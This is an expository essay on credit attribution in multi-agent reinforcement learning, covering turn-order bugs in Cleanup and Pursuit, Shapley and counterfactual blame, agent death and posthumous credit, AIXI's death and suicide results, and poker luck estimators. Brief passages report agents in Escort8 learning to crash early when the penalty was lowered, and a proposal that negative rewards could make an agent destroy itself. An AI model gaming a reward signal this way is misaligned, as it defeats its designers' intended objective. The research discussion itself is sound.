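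A fault like this can also distort measures of cooperation. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a newer collection of such environments, measures cooperation in its version of Cleanup by counting the tiles that agents clean. Alice would look like a free rider by that count whenever the program listed Bob first.

### What taking turns repairs

If Bob and Alice take turns and each looks at the river just before acting, Alice, who acts second, sees that N is already clean. She then knows that firing is pointless and can do something else. Terry and colleagues write that software built on AEC games prevents this class of bug.

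That is true of outdated observations, but the order of play still matters. If Bob moves first, F stays dirty at the end of the cycle unless Alice can reach it. Turn-taking makes the order an explicit rule, which the agents can learn. The protection also disappears if the program collects all the actions before carrying them out, as PettingZoo's converter for simultaneous environments does. A loop that then fires the collected beams one by one has the same bug.

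Calling the environment an agent does not fix the bug in Cleanup's beams, which involve no chance. If the environment agent fired both beams on its own turn, the bug would occur within that turn. A separate environment turn is more useful in Pursuit, because it shows how much of the reward depends on the evaders' moves. But a programmer could get the same information by recording the rewards before and after the evaders move, without calling the environment an agent.

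There are several other remedies:

- **Random order.** The program shuffles the list at every step. In the example, the agents then clean 1.5 tiles on average, and neither has a lasting advantage. But the second agent still acts on an outdated observation, and the game now has an extra chance event.
- **An explicit rule for conflicts.** The program works out both beams from the same picture of the river and only then cleans the tiles they hit. Both beams stop at N, and F stays dirty whatever the order. The designer still has to decide who gets credit for N.
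- **Delayed observations.** If the agents' observations are always a little old, they can learn to allow for changes they have not yet seen.
- **A table of rewards by source.** Each agent receives a row of numbers, with one entry for every agent or event that contributed to its reward. Terry and colleagues mention this option but think it would be hard to standardise and awkward for learning programs. It would have exposed the random component in Pursuit, but it would not have repaired Cleanup.

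In *MatrixWorld*, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2023) wrote explicit rules for another pursuit game, partly in response to Terry and colleagues' findings. The rules distinguish collisions with obstacles, teammates and opponents. After each kind, an agent may disappear, reach the tile and survive, or bounce back. The designer chooses the outcome to suit the application. For example, two drones that collide both crash, while a predator survives a collision with its prey. The rules also hold an agent solely responsible for hitting an obstacle, and both teammates responsible for colliding with each other. Responsibility between opponents depends on the case, since one side may have wanted the collision.

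Turn-taking is also slower. A program that steps through the agents one at a time makes many more function calls and cannot easily compute all their decisions in parallel. Terry and colleagues expect this to become a serious problem with significantly more than 10,000 agents. Speed is one reason simultaneous models remain common. SocialJax uses joint actions and runs its environments on graphics processors, and Guo and colleagues report training at least 50 times faster than with an earlier standard system.

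### The agent who eats and the agents who clean

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight language models on an extended version of Cleanup in which the agents must discover how their cleaning tools work. Over repeated trials, fewer and fewer agents cleaned. In a team of different models, one cooperative agent kept the apples growing for everyone but reduced its own return by doing so.

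Last-mover attribution would give this agent no credit, because the reward for an apple arrives when someone eats it. In the original version of Pursuit, last-mover attribution would credit every capture to the evaders, who move just before the game checks for captures. Swapping the evaders' move and the capture check would give all that credit to the pursuers. The source code of PettingZoo's *Pursuit* has no environment agent, so the evaders must move within some pursuer's step. The code marks the last pursuer in each cycle. If it resolves captures on that pursuer's step, that pursuer gets all the credit, even when it is on the other side of the board from the capture.

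Counterfactual attribution can credit the cleaner, but the result depends on which alternatives one compares. Suppose Bob and Carol each clean enough of the river for an apple to grow, and Alice eats it for a reward of 1. Removing either one's cleaning changes nothing, because the other's is enough. Removing one agent at a time therefore gives both cleaners a score of zero, although no apple would grow if neither cleaned.

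The Shapley value, another idea of Lloyd Shapley's, avoids this by considering groups. It adds the agents one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one adds. Bob makes the difference only in the order Alice, Bob, Carol, which is one of six:

| | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Last mover** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Remove one agent** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Shapley value** | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

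The Shapley scores always add up to the total, but the number of groups doubles with every extra agent. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, found that removing one agent at a time identified bottleneck agents as well as methods that need more computation. That fits the example, where Alice is a bottleneck and Bob and Carol can replace each other. They also found that different ways of intervening on an agent define different games and so give different scores. Asking a language model to judge the contributions did not reproduce the results of removing agents.

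*MACIE* (2025) compares an agent's actions with random ones instead of removing the agent. In its predator-prey test, one agent scores −8.3 and the other 3.3. Their normalised contributions are 71.4% and 28.6%. These figures are misleading without the signs, because the agent that did worse than random has the larger percentage.

### Splitting an effect between agents and environment

An action often affects a reward indirectly, by changing what other agents do and how the environment develops. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide the effect between these two routes. They start from a model like a POSG in which every agent sees the state, and write each random step as a fixed rule plus a hidden draw:

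$$S_{t+1}=f(S_t,A_t,U_{t+1})$$

$S_t$ is the state, $A_t$ contains the agents' actions, and $U_{t+1}$ is the draw. The agents' choices have their own draws. This is the same device as a random seed drawn at the root of a game tree. To ask what would have happened under a different action, an analyst works out which draws are compatible with the recorded play, changes the action and replays the game with those draws.

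The method compares three outcomes:

- $Y_0$ is the recorded outcome.
- $Y_1$ is the expected outcome if the agent had acted differently and everything else had followed from that.
- $Y_2$ is the expected outcome if the original action stands, but all agents afterwards act as they would have after the different action.

The total effect then splits into two parts:

$$Y_1-Y_0=(Y_2-Y_0)+(Y_1-Y_2)$$

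The first part is the effect through the agents' later behaviour, and the second is the effect through the environment. Changing the action while holding everyone's later actions fixed would give another measure of the environment's part, but that measure and the agents' part need not add up to the total, because the value of a later action can depend on the state in which an agent takes it.

One experiment by Triantafyllou and colleagues uses a grid in which a language model, the planner, tells two actors which coloured objects to fetch and where to deliver them. Some corridors impose random penalties, which are much smaller for an actor carrying an object of the corridor's colour. In the recorded run, both actors deliver pink objects, and the total reward is 183.2. The researchers then make the second actor pick up a green object instead. The planner redirects it through the green corridor,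 and in one replay the total is 199.0.

In that replay, the second actor pays penalties of 10, 15, 15 and 15. With a pink object, the same draws would have cost it 40, 50, 50 and 50, which is 135 more. $Y_2$ is therefore 199 − 135 = 64, and the effect splits as follows:

| Part of the effect | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Through the agents' later behaviour | 64 − 183.2 | −119.2 |
| Through the environment | 199 − 64 | +135 |
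| Total | 199 − 183.2 | +15.8 |

So a modest gain is the sum of a large loss and a slightly larger gain. Taking the green corridor would have been a bad idea with a pink object, but the green object made it cheap. (The published scores average many replays and discount later rewards, so they are not these exact figures.)

Triantafyllou and colleagues then use the Shapley value to divide the first part among the agents. All of it goes to the second actor, because the first actor would have behaved in the same way and the planner, though it does respond, cannot change the state of the grid directly.

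The split depends on which action the analyst changes. In a second experiment, the planner tells the second actor to fetch the green object, and it obeys. The total effect is the same as when the actor makes the switch itself, but now all of it passes through the actor's behaviour and none through the environment.

### Treating a patient with an AI assistant

The larger experiment uses a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI system recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician accepts it or substitutes another. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier.

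In one failed case, the clinician accepted mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had overridden the AI and given drugs to raise blood pressure, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. Of this effect, 0.374 passes through the later decisions of the clinician and the AI, and 0.446 through the patient's condition.

Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using such figures to assign blame. A clinician may be able to foresee how a drug will affect the patient but not how an unfamiliar AI system will react. If the part of the decision's effect that passes through the AI's responses is left out, the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision. This is a proposal about what people should be held responsible for, and the calculation cannot show whether the clinician should have known the AI system better.

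For a wider test, they generated 600 failed treatments and found 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. When they measured the clinician's and the AI's effects separately, the sum differed from the combined effect by up to 95%. The Shapley scores always added up to the combined effect, because they are defined that way. The clinician's share fell as the simulated clinician trusted the AI more, and reached zero when the clinician never overrode the AI. This shows only that the scores behave as expected.

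### The environment's part is not luck

The effect "through the environment" is one route by which a player's choice changes the reward, though it is easy to mistake for Nature's contribution. The farmer who planted early and met a frost would have earned 40 more by planting late in the same frost. Since there are no later decisions, the method assigns all 40 to the environment, even though the difference comes from the farmer's choice. To measure how much the frost mattered, an analyst has to change the weather and keep the planting date, much as luck-adjusted poker scores are computed by varying the cards.

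A further step in the method comes closer to locating chance. It divides the environment's part among the states according to how much more certain the estimate would become if the draws at each moment were known. On the grid, only the four moments when the second actor crosses penalty tiles receive a score. In the sepsis case, almost the entire score goes to step 13. But the score measures how much the analyst would learn from a draw, not whether the draw was good or bad luck, and it includes any randomness in the agents' own choices at that moment.

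All these results also depend on how the draws link the recorded play to the alternative. For the farmer's two possible frosts, there are at least three ways to link them:

| How the two frosts are linked | Late payoff, given a frost after early planting | Effect of planting late |
|---|---|---|
| The same frost comes either way | 60 | 40 |
| The two frosts are independent | 67 on average | 47 |
| The draws that bring frost to an early crop spare a late one | 70 | 50 |

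Triantafyllou and colleagues assume noise monotonicity, which gives a unique answer for each ranking of the possible next states. The analyst chooses the ranking, and a higher noise draw must never lead to a lower-ranked state. The answer is 40 if frosted crops rank below healthy ones for both planting dates, and 50 if the ranking is reversed for late crops only.

The designers knew the true link on the grid, and the exact values fell within the estimates' error margins, but nobody knows the true link in the sepsis simulator. Triantafyllou and colleagues repeated the sepsis experiment with five other randomly chosen rankings, and the average results led to similar conclusions. This is reassuring about the overall trends, but because blame concerns single cases, it matters that one patient's figures could still change with the ranking.

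### Attribution in teams of language models

Interest in these methods has grown with the use of language models in teams. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of such teams, treats the split between agents and environment as part of the theoretical basis for diagnosing their failures. Other methods in the survey use Shapley values to find the responsible agents and then look for the critical step in the log. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents weigh their expected reward against the responsibility they may incur when choosing what to do, as a driver might weigh a shorter journey against the blame for a possible collision.

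Replaying a team of language models takes a lot of computation because every agent must choose its actions again in the new situation. On the grid, the planner accounted for more than 90% of the computing time per replay, although it was a small model by current standards. Approximating Shapley values reduces the number of replays, and grouping consecutive states makes it less work to find the important moments. An analyst who has only a log and cannot rerun the agents must guess how they would have responded.

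## Agent death: recording what removed a player

In multi-agent learning, an agent "dies" when it stops acting while the episode, a single run of the game, continues for the others. For example, a soldier in a battle game gets shot, a robot's battery runs out, or a drone crashes. If the agents share their rewards, the dead agent's actions may contribute to rewards that arrive after its death. A POSG has a fixed set of agents that all act at every step, so the modeller has to decide what to put in the dead agent's place and whether later rewards still count towards its actions.

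Suppose Alice and Bob are trapped in a cave. If Alice blows up a wall, she dies and leaves the game, but Bob walks out two steps later and the team earns a reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the explosion is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 to the team. A learning program should credit Alice's action with that amount, but whether it does depends on how it represents her death.

### Three representations of a dead agent

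The simplest representation removes Alice from the turn order. In an AEC game, the next-agent function never selects her again. Terry and colleagues count this as an advantage of PettingZoo, because learning programs built on simultaneous models must handle lists of agents that suddenly change length. But an agent's reward for an action normally accumulates until its next turn. If Alice takes her final turn before Bob walks out, she has no later turn on which to receive the 10, and her record ends with 0. The formal reward function still covers her, so a modeller could keep adding up her rewards until the episode ends.

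A modeller can instead move Alice into an absorbing state, which she cannot leave until the episode ends. She still submits actions, but they have no effect:

$$p(o_i^{abs}\mid o_i^{abs},a_i)=1,\qquad P(s'\mid s,a)=P(s'\mid s,a^{-i})$$

Here $o_i^{abs}$ is the absorbing state of agent *i*, and $a^{-i}$ contains the actions of every agent except *i*. Alice is still in the game when the 10 arrives, so the program can pass its value back through her absorbing state and credit the explosion with the full 8.1. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) describes a game of this kind, which replaces every action of a dead player with "do nothing", hides the player from the others, and runs until everyone is dead.

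Masking also keeps a place for Alice in the data, but changes the input to the learning program's neural networks. Many programs train a critic, a network that predicts the team's future reward and so helps to judge each action. One kind of mask replaces the critic's input for Alice with a fixed vector, such as a row of zeros. Another makes the network skip her entry. Neither mask determines whether the program counts later rewards or cuts them off.

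| | What remains of Alice | Credit for the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| **Removed from the turn order** | nothing after her final turn | 0, unless the program carries later rewards back |
| **Absorbing state** | a state she cannot leave | 8.1 |
| **Masked inputs** | a fixed vector or a skipped entry | 8.1 if later rewards count, 0 if they do not |

### Learning to sacrifice an agent

In *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Cohen, Teng and colleagues at the game software company Unity Technologies named this difficulty the posthumous credit assignment problem. They accept that absorbing states solve it in theory, but argue that neural networks learn badly from them. The same absorbing state may precede a win or a loss, so the critic has to predict very different results from one input. The program also has to reserve places for the maximum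 number of agents, and process and store data for inactive ones.

In their first experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained networks outside a game to estimate the average of up to ten numbers between 0.25 and 0.75. An ordinary network needs ten inputs every time, so they filled the empty places with 0, as an absorbing state would. The network took longer to learn when more places could be empty. A network with attention, a mechanism that can process lists of any length, needed no filler and learned much faster. When the filler was 0.4, the ordinary network could never fully solve the task, because 0.4 could also be a real input.

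Cohen and colleagues then built a learning algorithm called MA-POCA, whose critic looks only at the agents still alive. In its simplest form, its target for an agent's action at time *t* is

$$y_t=r_t+\gamma V(\text{agents alive at } t+1)$$

where $r_t$ is the team's immediate reward and *V* is the critic's prediction. The explosion brings no immediate reward. One step later the critic values Bob's position at 9, so the target is 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, although Alice is no longer there. MA-POCA then subtracts the average value of the actions she might have taken. If her policy was to blow up the wall half the time, and the alternative was worth 0, that average is 4.05 and the explosion gets a score of +4.05.

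One of the test games, Dungeon Escape, requires a sacrifice. Five agents have to leave through a locked door, and a green dragon has the key. An agent that runs into this dragon removes both itself and the dragon, and the key drops. The whole team earns 1 if any agent gets out. Two pink dragons hunt the agents, and the episode ends if the green dragon reaches a portal.

With PPO, each agent learned from its own experience. The agents escaped about half the time, when one of them accidentally hit the green dragon. Their score fell during training because they learned to avoid the dragon. Agents trained with MA-POCA learned to make the sacrifice. Agents trained with COMA, an older algorithm that Cohen and colleagues had modified to use absorbing states, also learned to do so but took considerably longer.

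In Baton Pass, agents can also create new agents. An agent collects an orb, which gives the team a reward of 1, and then presses a button that produces another orb and another agent to collect it. After that, the old agent can only move out of the way or leave through an exit. Each living agent reduces the team's reward by 0.000125 per step, so agents that have finished their work should leave. MA-POCA again learned faster than COMA.

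Each algorithm had ten training runs per game. MA-POCA was also slightly faster than COMA in two games without births or deaths, so part of its lead comes from attention itself. But the lead was much larger in the two games with changing teams, which supports the complaint about absorbing states. PPO's failure in Dungeon Escape is the clearest evidence that posthumous credit matters, since its agents learned to avoid the one action the team needed.

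### Death masking in StarCraft

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tested several treatments of dead agents in battles from the computer game StarCraft II. In most of these battles, an agent is dead for about 20% of the time steps. Their algorithm, MAPPO, is a version of PPO whose critic sees the whole game during training. They compared four options:

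- **Zeros with an identity.** After an agent's death, the critic receives only zeros and the agent's identity number. Yu and colleagues call this death masking.
- **No mask.** The critic still receives the state of the battle, although the entries about the dead agent itself have dropped to zero.
- **No data after death.** The program discards the later steps and adds all later team rewards, suitably discounted, to the reward at the moment of death.
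- **Zeros alone.** The critic receives no identity number.

Death masking clearly beat having no mask and discarding the data. Without a mask, the critic receives a mixture of live and zeroed entries that is too rare in the data for it to learn well. Death masking gives it a single input for each dead agent, so it only has to learn that agent's average reward after death. The critic's errors were smaller with death masking in the vast majority of battles.

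Discarding the data after death is correct in theory, and in the cave it would give Alice's explosion the right value, 8.1. But it assigns all later reward to the step where the agent dies. If the rest of the battle is equally likely to yield 0 or 20, the reward at that step is one or the other, whereas a critic could have supplied the average of 10. The noisier estimate slows learning.

The case for the identity number is weaker. Yu and colleagues support it with one battle in which the agents have different roles. In their main results for that battle, MAPPO's median win rate was 84.4%, but the standard deviation over six runs was 34 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a large difference between two versions.

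Cohen and colleagues regard death masking as a variant of the absorbing state. Their advice to avoid absorbing states seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' results, but the two groups made different comparisons. Yu and colleagues did not test a critic that skips dead agents, and Cohen and colleagues gave COMA zeros without identity numbers.

### Later designs

Both approaches are still in use. *Merging model-based control with multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-agent cooperative teaming strategies* (2026) combines death masking with an identity number and an input that shows whether the agent is active. It also cuts off the value estimates of inactive agents.

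de Souza Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, use attention to skip lost agents. Their drones collect data from sensors on the ground, and some drones fail permanently during the mission. The team earns 10 for each new sensor and pays a small penalty on steps without one. A failed drone's final action gets the reward of that step and nothing later, so the design gives no posthumous credit.

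Despite that omission, De Souza Lamenza and colleagues found no evidence that posthumous credit was a practical issue in their task, and the drones worked well after losses even when they had been trained without failures. The contrast with Dungeon Escape makes sense because the drones fail at random and have no sacrifice to learn, whereas the dungeon team needs a sacrifice to get the key.

*TANDEM* (2026) instead builds on the open Dec-POMDP, a model of cooperative agents in which agents can join or leave during an episode. A single dynamics model covers the next state, the observations, and the arrival and departure of agents. This removes the need for a dummy Alice, but combining these events in one function makes it no easier to find out why she left.

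### The push and the wind

Suppose agent A pushes agent B onto a ledge, and the wind then blows B off with probability 0.25. B would have been safe without the push. An AEC game with an environment agent could record B's death like this:

| Step | Who acts | What happens | B's risk of falling, after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | pushes B onto the ledge | 0.25 |
| 2 | Environment | a gust blows B off | 1 |

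Last-mover attribution assigns the death to the environment, because B was still alive after A's step. Counterfactual attribution assigns it to A's push, because B would have survived in any wind without the push. A calmer wind would also have saved B, so the death required both the push and the gust. But A could have acted differently, while the wind followed fixed probabilities.

Because the environment has its own turn, the record shows that B survived the push and fell while no strategic player was acting. Together with the transition probabilities, it also shows that B still had a 75% chance of survival before the gust. If the gust were part of A's turn, a record of states might go straight from "B on safe ground" to "B dead", and a reader could not tell whether the push had killed B outright.

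However, the turn does not show who put B in danger. If B had walked onto the ledge voluntarily, the last step would be identical, but B's own move would have created the danger. Or suppose a rockfall was certain to kill B, and A pushed B onto the ledge to save B. The environment would still move last, but A's push would have lowered B's risk of death from 1 to 0.25.

A death on the environment's turn may not involve chance, because an environment agent can also apply fixed rules. If the ledge always collapsed under B's weight, B would still die on the environment's turn, with probability 1. When a modeller converts a POSG by queueing the actions, every death falls on the environment's turn, including one caused by another agent's direct shot.

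Without an environment agent, PettingZoo merges the gust with the turn of whoever acted just before it. Attributing the death to the last mover therefore identifies A, the pusher, only if A happened to act last. If a bystander, C, acted between the push and the gust, the death is attributed to C.

Some deaths have no clear counterfactual answer either, because the answer depends on how the chance events are linked, as with the farmer's two frosts. Suppose the wind also kills an agent on the flat ground, with probability 0.05. If a single gust strength determines both results, one fatal gust in five would have killed B anyway, so the push made the difference with probability 0.8. If the two draws are independent, that probability is 0.95. A reader can't tell from a turn labelled "environment" whether the draws were linked or independent.

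### Random death as discounting

Sometimes a modeller can leave death out of the game altogether. Suppose an agent earns 1 in every round and survives to the next round with probability 0.9. Its expected total is

$$1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-0.9}=10$$

An immortal agent that discounts each later round by a factor of 0.9 has the same total. If the mortal agent also discounts by a factor of 0.95, the two factors multiply to 0.855 and its total falls to about 6.9.

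The idea goes back to Shapley's 1953 stochastic games, where stopping probabilities keep the expected totals finite in the same way. These probabilities may vary with the state and the players' choices, and they act like a single discount factor only if they are the same in every state and for all choices.

Even then, only the expected totals are equal. The immortal agent's discounted total is always 10. One mortal agent in ten dies after the first round with a total of 1, and some live long enough to earn 30 or more. The discounted model contains no deaths, so it has no causes of death to record.

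The equivalence fails if survival depends on what the agent does. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a "perilous" environment with a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky one that gives 2 but half the time ends the game before the reward arrives. Rewards in successive steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3. If a modeller replaced death with an extra discount of 1/2 per step on both actions, always playing safe would be worth 1/3 and always taking the risk would still be worth 2/3, so the agent would wrongly choose the risky action.

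A single discount factor also misstates expected rewards when agents have different chances of survival. Suppose each agent earns 1 per round while alive, and half the agents survive each round with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.5. Their expected totals are 10 and 2, an average of 6, but discounting by the average survival probability of 0.7 gives only 3.3. Separate discount factors would work as long as one agent's death did not affect another's rewards. If two agents have to lift a crate together, and each survives a round with probability 0.9, both survive it with probability 0.81, and each expects a total of only about 5.3.

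Discounting also represents death correctly only if dying brings no reward or penalty and nothing counts afterwards. If dying carries a penalty of 5, the mortal agent's expected total is 10 − 5 = 5, since it eventually dies. A modeller can account for this by subtracting the expected penalty, 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, from every round. Posthumous team rewards are harder to include because they keep arriving at full value after the agent's death. The drone study instead stops these rewards at death. If each drone failed with probability 0.01 per step, regardless of its actions, the effect would be roughly that of multiplying the discount factor by 0.99. If the discount factor started at 0.99, the value of a steady reward of 1 per step would fall from 100 to about 50.

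The size of a death penalty can also affect what agents learn. In a task called Escort8, one crash ends the episode for the whole team. *Hierarchical Lead Critic based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test that lowered the crash penalty from 500 to 320. Early in training, crashing at once could then score better than playing on badly, and agents trained with a rival algorithm, HASAC, quickly learned to do so. The penalty comes from one agent's crash, but a learning program can wrongly spread it evenly over the team.

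### Missing probability and a single agent's death

The choice between removing an agent and giving it a dead state also arises when there is only one agent. AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is a theoretical agent that no computer could run. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Some of these programs stop producing output, and no general method can identify them all in advance, so AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than 1.

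Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing part as the probability of death. If an environment $\nu$ produces the observation and reward *e* with probability $\nu(e\mid h)$ after the history *h*, the probability of death is

$$L(h)=1-\sum_e \nu(e\mid h)$$

Suppose an agent sees a green light with probability 0.6 and a red light with probability 0.3. With the remaining 0.1 probability, it sees nothing, so it has nothing to respond to and never acts again. This resembles removing the agent from the turn order.

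Martin and colleagues then build an equivalent model in which the probabilities add up to 1. They add a "death" observation with probability 0.1 and a reward of 0. Death is an absorbing state, so once it appears, it repeats forever. Every policy has the same value in both models because the added terms in the sum are all multiplied by a reward of 0.

Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but it can change them when death has an implicit value of zero. Suppose an agent can either live forever with a reward of 0.4 per step or die immediately. It prefers to live. If the designer subtracts 1 from each reward, the agent gets −0.6 per step for living, while death is still worth zero because its value was never written down. The agent now prefers to die. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death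 if rewards are never negative and seeks it if they are always negative. With an explicit death state, the designer can subtract 1 there too, and the agent prefers to live again.

They suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device, since an agent might then destroy itself once it became able to. They also acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

An agent that does not know its environment has a further problem, because it can never observe its own death. Suppose it considers two environments equally likely, and they look the same, but one is safe and the other kills it with probability 0.1 per step. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous environment by 0.9. After surviving 20 steps, the agent gives the dangerous environment a probability of only about 11%, even if that is the environment it is in. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's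 estimate of its risk of death, along the path it actually takes, goes to zero whatever the true risk. AIXI may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. In a team, the survivors can learn from seeing a teammate die.

Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability represents death, because a program that stops making predictions may just be a poor model of a world that continues. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance. The agent then considers every way of assigning it to possible futures and judges each policy by the worst case. If the lowest possible reward is 0, this gives each policy the same value as treating the missing probability as death with a reward of 0.

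They disagree in the perilous environment, where the lowest reward is 1. There, the worst that can follow the missing observation is a reward of 1 per step. Another option, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, so the game never ends. The safe policy is worth 1 under all three readings, but the value of the risky policy changes:

| Meaning of the missing probability | Value of always taking the risk | Better policy |
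|---|---|---|
| **Death** | 2/3 | safe |
| **Ignorance, judged by the worst case** | 4/3 | risky |
| **None, after rescaling** | 2 | risky |

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death. They also admit that ignorance alone does not justify planning for the worst case.

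## Separating luck from skill in the Pluribus poker experiment

A poker player who loses a hand may have played badly or drawn bad cards. Researchers who test poker programs need to separate the two, at least on average over many hands, and they can because the rules of poker determine the exact odds of every card.

The obvious measure of skill is the average amount a player wins per hand, but this average takes many hands to settle. In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards in three stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. White and Bowling's *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation* gives the example of a two-player version with fixed bets, where the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about $6. The average over *n* hands then has a standard error, or typical error, of $6/√*n*.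 To estimate a player's average winnings per hand to within 5 cents with 95% confidence, a tester needs (1.96 × 6/0.05)² ≈ 55,000 hands.

The swings are larger in no-limit games, where players may bet all their chips. In 2015, a program called Claudico played 80,000 no-limit hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) notes that professionals consider this a huge margin, but that the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

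Bridge tournaments reduce luck by giving the same cards to several pairs of players. Two poker programs can play every deal twice, swapping seats the second time, but a human would remember the cards. Organisers of matches between humans and programs have therefore put two humans in separate rooms and given them opposite sides of the same deals. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, rates the improvement as modest.

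### Correcting for the cards

In 2006, Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues, in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*, proposed correcting each result after the hand, which leaves the game itself unchanged. The analyst first needs a value estimate *V* for each position, which is a guess at what the player will win from there on average. Suppose Nature moves at the node *h* and takes branch *a*. The luck at that node is the estimated value of what happened minus the average estimated value of what could have happened:

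$$L(h)=V(ha)-\sum_b p_c(b\mid h)\,V(hb)$$

Here $p_c(b\mid h)$ is Nature's probability for branch *b*. The adjusted result is the payoff minus the luck at every Nature node on the path:

$$\hat u(z)=u(z)-\sum_h L(h)$$

Suppose a player draws one of two equally likely cards, with estimated values of +10 and −10, which average 0. The player draws the +10 card and wins 12. The luck is 10 − 0 = 10, so the adjusted result is 12 − 10 = 2.

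White and Bowling describe the remaining 2 as the value of the player's seat plus skill. "Skill" here covers everything the players did after the deal, including the opponent's moves, so a terrible call by the opponent also raises the 2.

Zinkevich and colleagues describe a hand in which Alice has two jacks and Bob has a six and a five. The first three shared cards include two more sixes, and Bob wins nine small bets. Alice had a large advantage before the sixes came, and at the end she checked where most players would have bet, which saved her one large bet. Zinkevich and colleagues conclude that Alice outplayed Bob and lost because of the cards, whereas last-mover attribution would assign the loss to her final call.

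### Why the correction averages zero

The correction would be useless if it favoured one player in the long run. It does not, however bad the value estimates are. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose play has reached the Nature node *h*. Nature takes each branch *a* with probability $p_c(a\mid h)$, and these probabilities add up to 1, so the average luck at *h* is

$$\sum_a p_c(a\mid h)\,V(ha)-\sum_b p_c(b\mid h)\,V(hb)=0$$

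2. The players' policies affect how often play reaches *h*. But the average contribution of *h* is the probability of reaching it times zero, which is zero for any policies.
3. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the total luck in a hand also averages zero. The adjusted results therefore have the same long-run average as the raw ones.

Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. Burch and colleagues stress the practical benefit that players cannot improve their expected score by changing their play to suit the scoring method.

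To see the effect of different estimates, suppose the player in the two-card game always wins 12 with the good card and loses 6 with the bad one:

| Estimated values (good card, bad card) | Adjusted result with good card | Adjusted result with bad card | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No correction** | 12 | −6 | 3 |
| **+10, −10** | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| **+4, −4** | 8 | −2 | 3 |
| **−10, +10** | 22 | −16 | 3 |
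| **+12, −6** | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The average is 3 in every row, but the spread varies. Estimates with the wrong signs spread the results more than no correction does, while exact estimates remove all the variation. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that using exact expected payoffs gives the smallest possible variance for an unbiased score based on the same known probabilities.

Their own estimates came from a fixed betting policy designed by an expert. In a match between a strong human and a program, it took about 800 hands to establish from the raw winnings that the human was better, and about 100 from the adjusted results. White and Bowling replaced the expert's policy with estimates learned from earlier hands and named the method MIVAT. For two-player poker with fixed bets, they trained it on 450,000 hands and tested it on 50,000 others. When the test hands came from a program playing humans,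 MIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 58%. With six players, it reduced the standard deviation by only 18%.

### When nobody knows the odds

The proof depends on the analyst using the same probabilities as Nature. Suppose the good card comes with probability 0.6, but the analyst believes it is 0.5 and estimates luck as +10 for the good card and −10 for the bad one. The estimated luck then averages 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 instead of zero. The player wins an average of 0.6 × 12 − 0.4 × 6 = 4.8 per hand, but the adjusted average is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8. Playing more hands would not correct the error, because the adjusted average would still approach 2.8.

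If the analyst uses the probabilities *q*, the error at a node, each time play reaches it, is

$$\sum_a\big(q(a\mid h)-p_c(a\mid h)\big)\,V(ha)$$

In poker, anyone can calculate $p_c$ by counting the cards left in the deck, but a farmer's frost risk can only be estimated. Any error in that estimate would distort the assessment of the farmer's skill.

A computer simulation is an easier case, even if it is too complicated to write out as a game tree. White and Bowling suggest finding the places where the program calls its random number generator and comparing the situation before and after each call. This requires knowing the odds of each draw, but the draws don't have to be modeled as a Nature player's moves.

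### AIVAT: players with known policies

Chance in poker comes from the players as well as the cards, because good players randomise, for example by bluffing with only some of their weak hands. MIVAT leaves this variation in the score. Burch and colleagues remove part of it with AIVAT, which also applies MIVAT's correction for the cards to the actions of any player whose policy is known.

Suppose a program bluffs with probability 1/3 in some position. Its estimated payoff is 3 after a bluff and 0 after a check, for an average of 1. If it bluffs, AIVAT subtracts 3 − 1 = 2 from its result. If it checks, AIVAT adds 1. This removes the luck in the program's random choice but keeps the average of 1, which comes from its policy.

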